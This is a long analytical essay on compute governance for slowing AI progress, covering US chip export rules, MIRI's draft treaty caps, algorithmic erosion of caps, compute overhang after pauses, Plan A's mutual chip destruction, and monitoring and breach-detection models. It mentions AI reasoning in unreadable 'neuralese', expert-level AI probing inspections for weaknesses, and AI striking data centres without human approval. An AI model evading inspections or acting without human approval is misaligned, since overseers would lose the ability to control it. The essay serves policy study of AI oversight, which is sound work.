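The United States has loosened restrictions on direct chip sales to China while tightening those on indirect access. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve H200 exports to China. Licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to US customers. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still cannot be exported to China.

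On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). An exporter needs a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world that will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face limits on future supplies.

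Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, projects that rented foreign chips could make up a quarter of China's AI compute at the end of 2026 and a third at the end of 2027. If the rule cut off access to all of these chips, China's lag would lengthen as follows.

| Rented share of China's compute | Added lag with no sharing | Added lag with full sharing |
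|---|---|---|
| A quarter (end of 2026) | 2.5 months | 1.4 months |
| A third (end of 2027) | 3.5 months | 2 months |

These are upper limits on the rule's effect, because it restricts new exports without removing chips already in data centres, and Chinese companies could replace some of the lost capacity with smuggled or legally imported chips. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts count the new curbs among several strains on the fragile détente between the United States and China.

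## Caps on training runs and their erosion by better algorithms

Export controls set one country back relative to another but leave the leader free to train ever larger models. A worldwide cap on the compute used in any single training run would limit the leader too, but it would become less effective because better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model each year without exceeding it.

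### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty built around such a cap. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely. They think this could take decades. Under the treaty, existing AI systems could stay in use.

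| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Several models from 2025 already exceed the cap. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the cap this low because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous system would need.

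The limit on chips helps enforce the cap. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 FLOP and about four years to perform 10^24, so using a small hidden cluster to break the cap would be hard.

The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think capabilities would otherwise keep rising through better algorithms. With steady progress, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If efficiency triples each year, one H100 will be able to do in two and a half years what 16 can do today, and home computers would eventually be enough. A breakthrough could have the same effect with little warning. Scher and colleagues credit the Transformer with a 7.2-fold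 efficiency gain, equal to about two years of normal progress. Someone might also find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than deep learning.

They expect enforcement to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that training runs between the two thresholds use only approved methods.

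The coalition could instead lower the cap as algorithms improve. With efficiency tripling each year, it would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP within 4.2 years to hold capabilities constant. By then, 16 H100s could exceed the cap in two weeks, and inspectors would have to find clusters of that size all over the world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example in which, at the same rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

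### How fast the cap erodes

Suppose the largest training runs before the cap used 100 times as much compute as it allows. This is close to the real gap, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 66 times the proposed cap. Software efficiency then has to improve 100-fold before a permitted run can match those models, which takes

years = log(100) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

| Yearly gain | Years to match | What the estimate measures |
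|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | Benchmark performance for a given amount of training compute |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | Compute needed to repeat a known capability, 2023–2025 (median) |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | The same data, as a weighted average |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the threefold estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They started from a scaling law that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it trained on. They assumed that each parameter and each piece of text became more effective at a steady rate, and estimated those rates from hundreds of models. The method treats all companies as having equally good software at any given time, which Epoch AI acknowledges is false.

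The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks onto a single capability scale. The paper uses 12 of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute provides, and attributes the rest of the improvement to software. As a check, it also measures how quickly the compute needed for a given capability fell. The median decline was about tenfold a year, but individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper describes this method as quite unreliable.

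The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Scher used a version of that simpler method. For each of 12 capability levels, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the decline in compute. The estimated reduction ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year across the levels. Scher's weighted average is 60-fold, but it falls to about 25-fold without the highest result, while the median hardly changes.

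His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, so a 100-fold gap could take anywhere from 10 months to more than six years to close. The threefold estimate is no more precise. Its 95% interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, which would close the same gap in about one to 11 years. If AI took over the research, efficiency could rise even faster, depending on the returns to software research.

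### Matching old models and surpassing them

Scher's rates apply to catch-up, which is reaching a known capability with less compute than its first developer used. Frontier progress is using better software to reach capabilities that no model has had before.

Catch-up can be faster because developers know that the capability is possible and can use distillation. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was distilled from, with 3% of that model's training compute. Scher also compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold efficiency gain per year.

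Some of this apparent progress may come from how it is measured. A commenter on Scher's post argued that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. Davidson noted that longer reasoning is also a way around a training cap. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of ten times more training compute on some benchmarks, which is half of a 100-fold gap on a logarithmic scale.

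DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, was trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost four times MIRI's proposed cap. Scher predicted that within a year a model trained with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP would match it on the same index. Even the sceptical commenter predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is also well below the cap.

A cap would therefore probably erode in two stages. At first, developers could use the strongest existing models to generate training data for smaller ones, and catch-up rates would apply. Once permitted models matched those models, further progress would depend on frontier rates, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but doesn't provide a way to exceed it.

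If algorithmic efficiency improved 16-fold a year for catch-up and threefold a year at the frontier, permitted runs would match the old 10^26 FLOP models after 1.7 years and would need another 4.2 years to gain the next factor of 100 in effective compute. The 60-fold rate is therefore a poor basis for estimating how long a cap could hold back superintelligence, though it may predict well how soon many more groups could train today's best models.

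### The compute behind past innovations

These calculations all assume that algorithms keep improving at their old pace, even though a cap might slow the research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute researchers had needed for earlier improvements. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft agreement.

He listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

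| Innovation | Purpose | Total compute | Hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Basic design of language models | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 85 TFLOP/s |
| FlashAttention | Faster calculation on the same chips | 6 × 10^20 FLOP | 2,540 TFLOP/s |
| ZeRO | Spreading a model's memory over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 TFLOP/s |

One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, and an H100 performs about 1,000 TFLOP/s. ZeRO needed little calculation because its inventors could test it without training a whole model, but they needed many chips. A quarter of the innovations likewise needed little calculation but many chips.

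Barnett considers two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits how much computation a developer may do in a given period, for example 10^21 FLOP a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips a developer may own or use. Even a FLOP cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or a hardware cap of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations he studied. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also doubts that US export controls slow it much in rival countries.

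MIRI's cap on single runs, 10^24 FLOP, is far looser than either of these. The Transformer took less than a ten-thousandth of that in total, and a developer could make any number of approved runs just below the cap.

This may change, because innovations are taking more compute to develop. Among those that needed substantial compute, the amount used rose 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used rose 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

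His figures omit failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The research therefore used more compute than his figures show, and a cap might do more than he estimates. But researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon poor ideas sooner. They might also turn to methods that suit small models, which would erode a cap on training faster.

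### Gains that depend on scale

Barnett counts each innovation once, however much it improved efficiency. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of the gains and whether they depend on scale. An advance is compute-independent if it helps small and large models about equally, and compute-dependent if it helps large models a lot but does little for small ones or even makes them worse.

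The team tested several algorithmic advances on scaled-down versions of GPT-2, measuring how much less compute a model needed with them to reach the same accuracy. Three compute-independent advances together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Compute-dependent advances made the smaller models worse, but this loss shrank to about zero as model size increased.

For larger models, the team relied on published results, which suggest that the Transformer brought a 20- to 50-fold gain. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, team member Josephson (2025) attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to compute-dependent advances. He expects hardware limits to slow progress but not stop it, because they make such advances harder to find and test. The team's experiment is weak evidence for gains that large, since its main model had only 165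 million parameters and no compute-dependent advance clearly helped it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with compute. Most other innovations gave less than a twofold gain each, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their individual gains.

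By extending these trends to the scale of training runs in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012.

| Source of the gain | Size at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. But the estimate for 2023 is uncertain because it extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs.

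Gundlach and colleagues argue that some of the algorithmic progress measured since 2017 came from using known algorithms at larger scale. They illustrate this with a series of models that share the same modern design but have growing training budgets. The design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer doesn't grow. If so, a fixed cap would end this source of progress, because no one could use the design at a larger scale. They conclude that regulatory limits on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

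Scale dependence explains Scher's catch-up rates less easily, because his data track models that reach the same capability with less and less compute. Better training data is a more likely cause. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of a public model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain over the whole period, while better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain.

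Together, these improvements raised efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, and at that rate a 100-fold gap would take ten years to close. Patel and Han say their figure may be too low because some advances help only at larger scale and the study excludes synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has produced many of the recent gains.

### Why both findings can hold

The Transformer's inventors needed only eight chips and 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop it, a small amount of compute by Barnett's measure. It also provides the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, and that gain grows with the size of the training run. A strict cap on experiments would have allowed researchers to invent the Transformer but not to get most of its benefits.

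Sanderson and colleagues make the same distinction. They classify an advance by the scale at which it improves results, and note that researchers may first identify a compute-dependent advance in a small experiment. It is hard to tell which small results will matter in a large model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Others might look useless in small tests, and researchers might then never test them at a larger scale.

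Davidson doubts that this is a serious obstacle, because researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that experiments at leading companies are small only compared with the largest runs, since they may use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

How much a cap slows research therefore depends on how high it is. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 80 times the training budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. Under that limit, developers could still exploit nearly all the gains in the Gundlach analysis and could test new ideas at the same scale. The cap would mainly block advances whose value is apparent only in larger runs. If it halved the yearly improvement in efficiency, measured in orders of magnitude, every time in the erosion table would double. At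 the threefold rate, for example, the time would rise from 4.2 to 8.4 years.

Other parts of the agreement would probably slow research more than the cap. Experiments on dozens of H100s would have to take place in monitored facilities, where inspectors would reject unapproved methods in any run above 10^22 FLOP. But Patel and Han's largest runs used only a thousandth of that and still showed which datasets were better. A team could do much of this work unmonitored on 16 chips, so the coalition would have to rely on the research ban to prevent it.

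## Compute overhang when a cap is lifted

A cap on training runs limits how companies use their chips but doesn't stop factories from making more. If the cap ends, or someone breaks it, companies can put all the chips they have accumulated into frontier development at once. This compute overhang makes progress after the cap faster than it would have been before it.

### What a pause gains and loses

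Suppose governments pause a one-year takeoff at its start for three years, while compute grows tenfold. By the formula behind the AI Futures Project's tenfold-cut estimates, ten times the compute makes takeoff about five times as fast, so after the pause it takes 0.2 years. It ends after 3.2 years instead of one. The pause has delayed the end by 2.2 years, but takeoff is five times as steep. In general,

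delay = P − T × (1 − 1/N)

P is the length of the pause, T is the normal length of takeoff, and N is the speedup from the extra compute. However large N is, the overhang can offset at most T (one year here) of the delay from the pause.

In Gan's model of a pause agreement, takeoff runs from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI and lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. The table applies his equations to pauses that begin at Automated Coder.

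| Length of pause | Growth in compute | Takeoff after the pause | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16-fold | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64-fold | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months, and a three-year pause by less than two years. Opponents of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on large training runs warned of this kind of rebound, and some thought a pause would do more harm than good. In these models, a pause can't make takeoff end earlier, because at any later date companies have the same number of chips they would have had without the pause, and less advanced software. But a pause does make takeoff steeper, and a steeper takeoff may be more dangerous than an earlier one.

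The early 2020s are a partial parallel, because AI developers had been spending far less on training than they could afford. Cotra's forecast implied a thousandfold rise in spending on the largest run by 2025. Developers did raise spending quickly, but they first had to buy chips and build data centres, whereas after a pause of the kind in the table, the chips would already be installed.

A limit on chip production leaves much less overhang, since companies restart with roughly the chips they had before. Some overhang remains because companies can move chips between uses. If Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on capabilities research ended, the company in their example could return to its old allocation the same day, which would increase its research compute 4.3-fold without any new chips.

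Regulators can also prevent a rebound by keeping some limits after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a policy called learn-then-replay. A company first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, with the same amount of research compute at each stage. If it starts that path a year late, its total compute has quadrupled, so an eighth of its chips can do the research that would have taken half of them. Takeoff is no steeper than it would have been without the delay, and the company can use the spare chips for more safety research or for customers.

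In Gan's scenario, putting all the spare compute into safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. That result assumes safety research is just productive enough for the policy to meet its limits on risk and delay. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of that value over the first two. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. The policy also depends on regulators still being in control when development restarts, so it offers no protection if the agreement has collapsed.

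### Slowing software while compute grows

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes a pause that would create a large overhang. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave as they naturally would, including trying to thwart it.

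In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI keeps improving until 2035, mostly because compute keeps growing. The two countries pause frontier development that year, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and companies train models only in audited data centres.

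The agreement slows software progress in two ways. Companies must publish their research, which makes investing in better algorithms less profitable because competitors can use them. Governments also forbid companies from using algorithms they consider too dangerous. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

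The preference for compute over algorithms is based partly on safety. Developers with plenty of chips can build very large models that reason in readable text, while those with fewer chips may turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numerical signals that people can't read. Software also leaks more easily than hardware. A secret project can also use an algorithm that makes AI more capable on a given number of chips, whereas a new data centre helps only the people who control it.

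Compute growth also leaves secret projects far behind. A reader asked why the scenario's secret Chinese project takes more than ten years to do what an unrestricted project would do in one. One of the plan's authors replied that the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. By the slowdown formula, having 200 times less research compute makes progress about 41 times slower. A more than tenfold slowdown is therefore plausible even if a lot of published software reaches the secret project.

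A sudden breakthrough could change this calculation. Replying to a reader who raised this possibility, *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that architectures that work far better with far less compute have historically been rare, and that there is no apparent reason for them to become more common under the plan.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles behind the plan: buying time, publishing research, spreading AI across companies and countries, and keeping progress reversible. It reports that the plan's authors see a 5 to 20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

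### A takeoff in weeks or hours

The plan's fourth principle is a response to the overhang. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson argues that the growing stock of chips would make any later loss of control much worse. He quotes the plan's takeoff supplement, where world compute grows by about 0.7 OOM a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 OOM a year from 2034 to 2040. He concludes that compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

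These figures are about right. Three years at 0.7 OOM per year give a 126-fold increase. Another year at that rate and six at 0.2 OOM per year give a further 80-fold increase, for a total of about 10,000-fold. Davidson also uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase therefore makes it 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase makes it 625 times as fast, which he rounds to 600.

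The second result is very sensitive to the fivefold estimate, because the calculation raises it to the fourth power. The AI Futures Project's simulations of a tenfold cut gave an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 for the slowdown. Gan's square-root rule implies a 3.2-fold slowdown. The table shows how long a one-year takeoff would last under each value.

| Speedup from ten times the compute | Agreement collapses in 2033 | Agreement collapses in 2040 |
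|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (Gan's rule) | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 3.5 (low end of the simulations) | 4 weeks | 2 days |
| 5 (Davidson's figure) | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 8 (high end of the simulations) | 6 days | 2 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of a single tenfold change, but Davidson applies that estimate four times in a row. Some steps also take time however many chips a company has. For example, a company can shorten a week-long training experiment only as far as it can divide the work among more chips. Davidson's estimate for 2033 is therefore more credible than his estimate for 2040, but even a five-week takeoff would leave governments very little time to react.

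Two features of the plan could make the takeoff shorter still. AI reaches the level of top human experts by 2035, so if the agreement collapsed after that, less of the takeoff would remain. Companies would also have published algorithms that governments had forbidden them to use, and a country that broke the agreement could adopt them all almost immediately.

Even so, the pause would delay superintelligence by years. If a one-year takeoff would otherwise have started in 2030, a collapse in 2033 would mean a delay of about two years, and a collapse in 2040 about nine. Davidson objects that the takeoff after the pause would be much more dangerous, and that more and more companies and countries could start one. A project that secretly broke the agreement might build superintelligence within a week, and the fear that someone else was about to do so would tempt others to go first.

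How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson notes that if an ordinary intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of causing human extinction, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

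### Destroying the extra chips

Kokotajlo and his co-authors knew about the overhang, which Davidson had raised in comments on a draft. They respond by making each country's new chips vulnerable to the other, an arrangement called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Chips stop working unless they receive regular encrypted messages from the rival country. If either country breaks the agreement, the other destroys the violator's data centres and stops sending the messages.

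Each country also keeps some compute in storage that its rival can't reach, in the same proportions as before the agreement. Destroying the rest would therefore return the world to roughly its old stock of chips and remove most of the overhang. The United States would hold 80% of what remained, China 8% and everyone else 12%.

Davidson doubts that anyone would detect a breach quickly enough. If takeoff lasts a couple of weeks, a few days' delay could be fatal. The offending country could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres, giving it a head start in rebuilding. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the inspections.

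A power might also be able to defend its data centres, for example by flying in troops or secretly disabling the mechanism that shuts down the chips. The arrangement gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, it would probably place some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer stop Europe without China's help, and Europe and China could even break the agreement together.

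Davidson worries most that a country might be able to carry out the threat but choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, whereas Plan A needs a country to attack even though it knows the other will retaliate. If the United States broke the agreement, China could either destroy American data centres and lose its own, or keep its data centres and race.

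Racing might look better to China's leaders. In 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States (20% of the world's total versus 35%), but only a tenth as much if both lost everything outside storage. The economic damage would also be certain and immediate. To prevent the offender from rebuilding quickly, China would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to get the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying an economy would be far greater.

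The threat is therefore credible only while leaders in both countries are convinced that a fast takeoff would be unacceptably dangerous. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres after a breach without waiting for human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

His doubts concern a central part of the plan. Replying to a commenter, one of its authors defended scaling compute instead of algorithms specifically in the context of a reversible agreement with mutual destruction of chips. That defence no longer applies if countries would not destroy the chips.

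Davidson also worries that if the agreement collapsed and nobody destroyed any chips, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it does now. By then, the plan would have nearly closed the American lead in compute and made the best algorithms public. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

### The shrinking time to respond

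Gan calculates how compute growth affects the time a country has to respond to a breach. In his main example, both countries freeze their capabilities and a follower with a six-month lag secretly resumes research. The follower would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, by his equation for its progress, if it started on the first day of the pause. It would take 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two years, because it would have more chips to close the same capability gap.

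To decide whether the two countries would keep to an agreement, Gan assigns values to the possible outcomes for each.

| Outcome for one country | Assumed payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks the agreement and its rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Inspectors discover a breach at an average rate of m times a month. If they do so within the response window of w months, the other country resumes development and both end up racing. The chance that a breach goes undetected for that long is e^(−mw), so a country has no reason to cheat if

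2.5 ≥ 1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0) × e^(−mw)

If m is the monitoring rate in discoveries a month and w is the response window in months, monitoring deters cheating when mw is at least 0.383, which corresponds to a 32% chance of detection. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation adds only 1.5 over racing, so neither country will accept a monitoring rate above about 0.056. At that rate, the response window must be at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

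| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified safety research, equal in both countries | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never |
| Two months needed to resume development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader, without diffusion | Never |

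The date depends on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence. He assumes that controlling the future is worth four times as much as surviving without control, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. When he replaces these probabilities with the much higher risks from his own takeoff scenario, the countries would cooperate only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so its threat to respond isn't credible.

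Monitoring can deter cheating without reliably preventing it. At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. In the model, both sides can still end up racing even when cooperation is worthwhile for both.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than the date. The effect depends on how fast compute grows, and without growth the response window would not shrink. In the main example, compute has grown about ninefold by month 18.9. At 0.2 OOM a year, the middle of Plan A's range for the years after 2034, the same growth would take 4.7 years, almost as long as the planned pause from 2035 to 2040. At 0.3 OOM a year, it would take just over three years. Plan A also brings China closer to the American level, and in Gan's model closely matched rivals have less time to respond.

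### Restricting chips and letting software advance

The opposite policy would stop countries from making chips or building chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Davidson favours starting this way, though he is unsure which policy is safer overall. If the agreement collapsed, there would be no large stock of new chips, so takeoff would be slower and it would be easier for governments to pause again.

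A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a version of Plan A that would heavily restrict compute supply instead of setting rules about algorithms. The commenter thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures, but gives no calculation.

In the AI Futures Model, the 2029 freeze, shortly before takeoff, delayed superintelligence by only about four years. By the slowdown formula, extending the delay to 15 years would also require cutting compute to about a seventh when takeoff begins, and extending it to 30 years would require a cut to about an eighteenth. These figures are rough because they combine results from two versions of the model. An earlier freeze would need a smaller cut, since the 2027 freeze delayed Automated Coder alone by nine years.

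The strongest argument for restricting hardware is that it is easier to enforce. Chips, factories and lithography machines are physical objects, while regulators trying to slow algorithms would have to judge a constant stream of technical papers from many countries. Another commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a harmless-looking method that turns out to make models more capable. Several companies would copy it before American officials could understand it and persuade other governments to act. The commenter doubted that regulating algorithms could slow progress more than twofold.

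This commenter would go further and have governments dismantle the chip industry by destroying many existing chips, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines. The commenter estimates that even if the agreement then failed, rebuilding all this and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. China's attempt to build its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine somewhat supports the lower end of that range. Another commenter says the effort began around 2019 and has a reported target of 2028 for producing working chips, even with help from former engineers of the Dutch manufacturer ASML.

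An author of Plan A replied that dismantling the advanced chip industry might be as good as the plan or better, but would make secret projects more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage when everyone else has hundreds of millions, but it could be decisive in a world without the industry. Its owners might improve their algorithms by one or two orders of magnitude during the 2030s and be close to automating AI research by 2040, while negotiations over a safe restart dragged on.

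The commenter put the chance that spies would find such a project at more than 70%, and noted that its chips would probably wear out after about five years. A secret project might also gain more under Plan A, because it could take over some of the world's huge stock of chips and robots. In a world with few of either, it would have to build its own, and other countries would probably notice.

Leaks are a problem for Davidson's version too, because secret projects can use the software that legitimate companies develop. He suggests better information security and a preference for algorithms that work well only with a lot of compute. Developers could also design software and chips together so that the software runs badly on anyone else's hardware. Evidence that much past progress depended on scale makes the preference for compute-heavy algorithms more plausible, though a tight limit on chips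 would also reduce how much legitimate developers gain from them.

Davidson's main reason for beginning with software is that governments could change their minds later. If they found they could not make the new models safe, they could allow more chips and go back to larger, more readable models, although this would take time. A country that started with Plan A and then lost confidence in the inspections would have to destroy data centres and factories that its economy had come to depend on.

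## Sensitivity to returns on software research

Davidson suggests stopping chip production while letting software advance. This would delay AI progress only if software advances slowly on its own. How fast it advances depends on the return to research labour once AI supplies that labour, and on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. The models treat these inputs very differently, with Whitfill and colleagues leaving labour out of software research and GATE leaving out experiments.

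### When AI supplies the research labour

Suppose AI does all of a company's research and, for the moment, this research needs no experiments. Research labour is then proportional to K × S, where K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, and the law of software progress becomes

growth rate of S = (K × S)^λ × S^(−β) = K^λ × S^(λ−β)

Here λ measures only the gain from more labour and excludes any gain from more experiment compute. If K stops growing, progress accelerates when λ is larger than β and fades when λ is smaller. The point where the two are equal, r = λ/β = 1, is the threshold given earlier for a software intelligence explosion.

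The table shows how long effective compute takes to rise by four orders of magnitude (OOMs) after AI takes over the research. Software initially improves by 1 OOM a year, and β is 0.5. Without a restriction, compute for training and for running AI researchers grows by 0.5 OOM a year. The growth stop begins on the day AI takes over the research.

| Returns (r) | No restriction | Growth stop | Added delay |
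|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 0.3 years |
| 1.25 | 1.3 years | 2.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 1 | 1.8 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.8 | 2.3 years | 6.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years | 15.6 years | 12.4 years |

Stopping compute growth adds about three months to takeoff at one end of the table and more than 12 years at the other. When returns on software research are 1.25, Davidson's 2023 estimate, the stop nearly doubles the length of takeoff but doesn't prevent it. When returns are 0.5, software is improving at a tenth of its original rate by the end.

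Above the threshold, the equation eventually gives infinite efficiency. At r = 1.25, this happens 3.5 years after growth stops. Real software has limits, so the returns must fall at some point.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a machine able to design better machines need not cause an intelligence explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them. They are responding to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" cause one.

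### Estimates of the returns

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these gains into equivalent computing time and measures research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are also consistent with a value slightly above 1. Tests take compute as well as labour, so this figure doesn't isolate the returns to labour.

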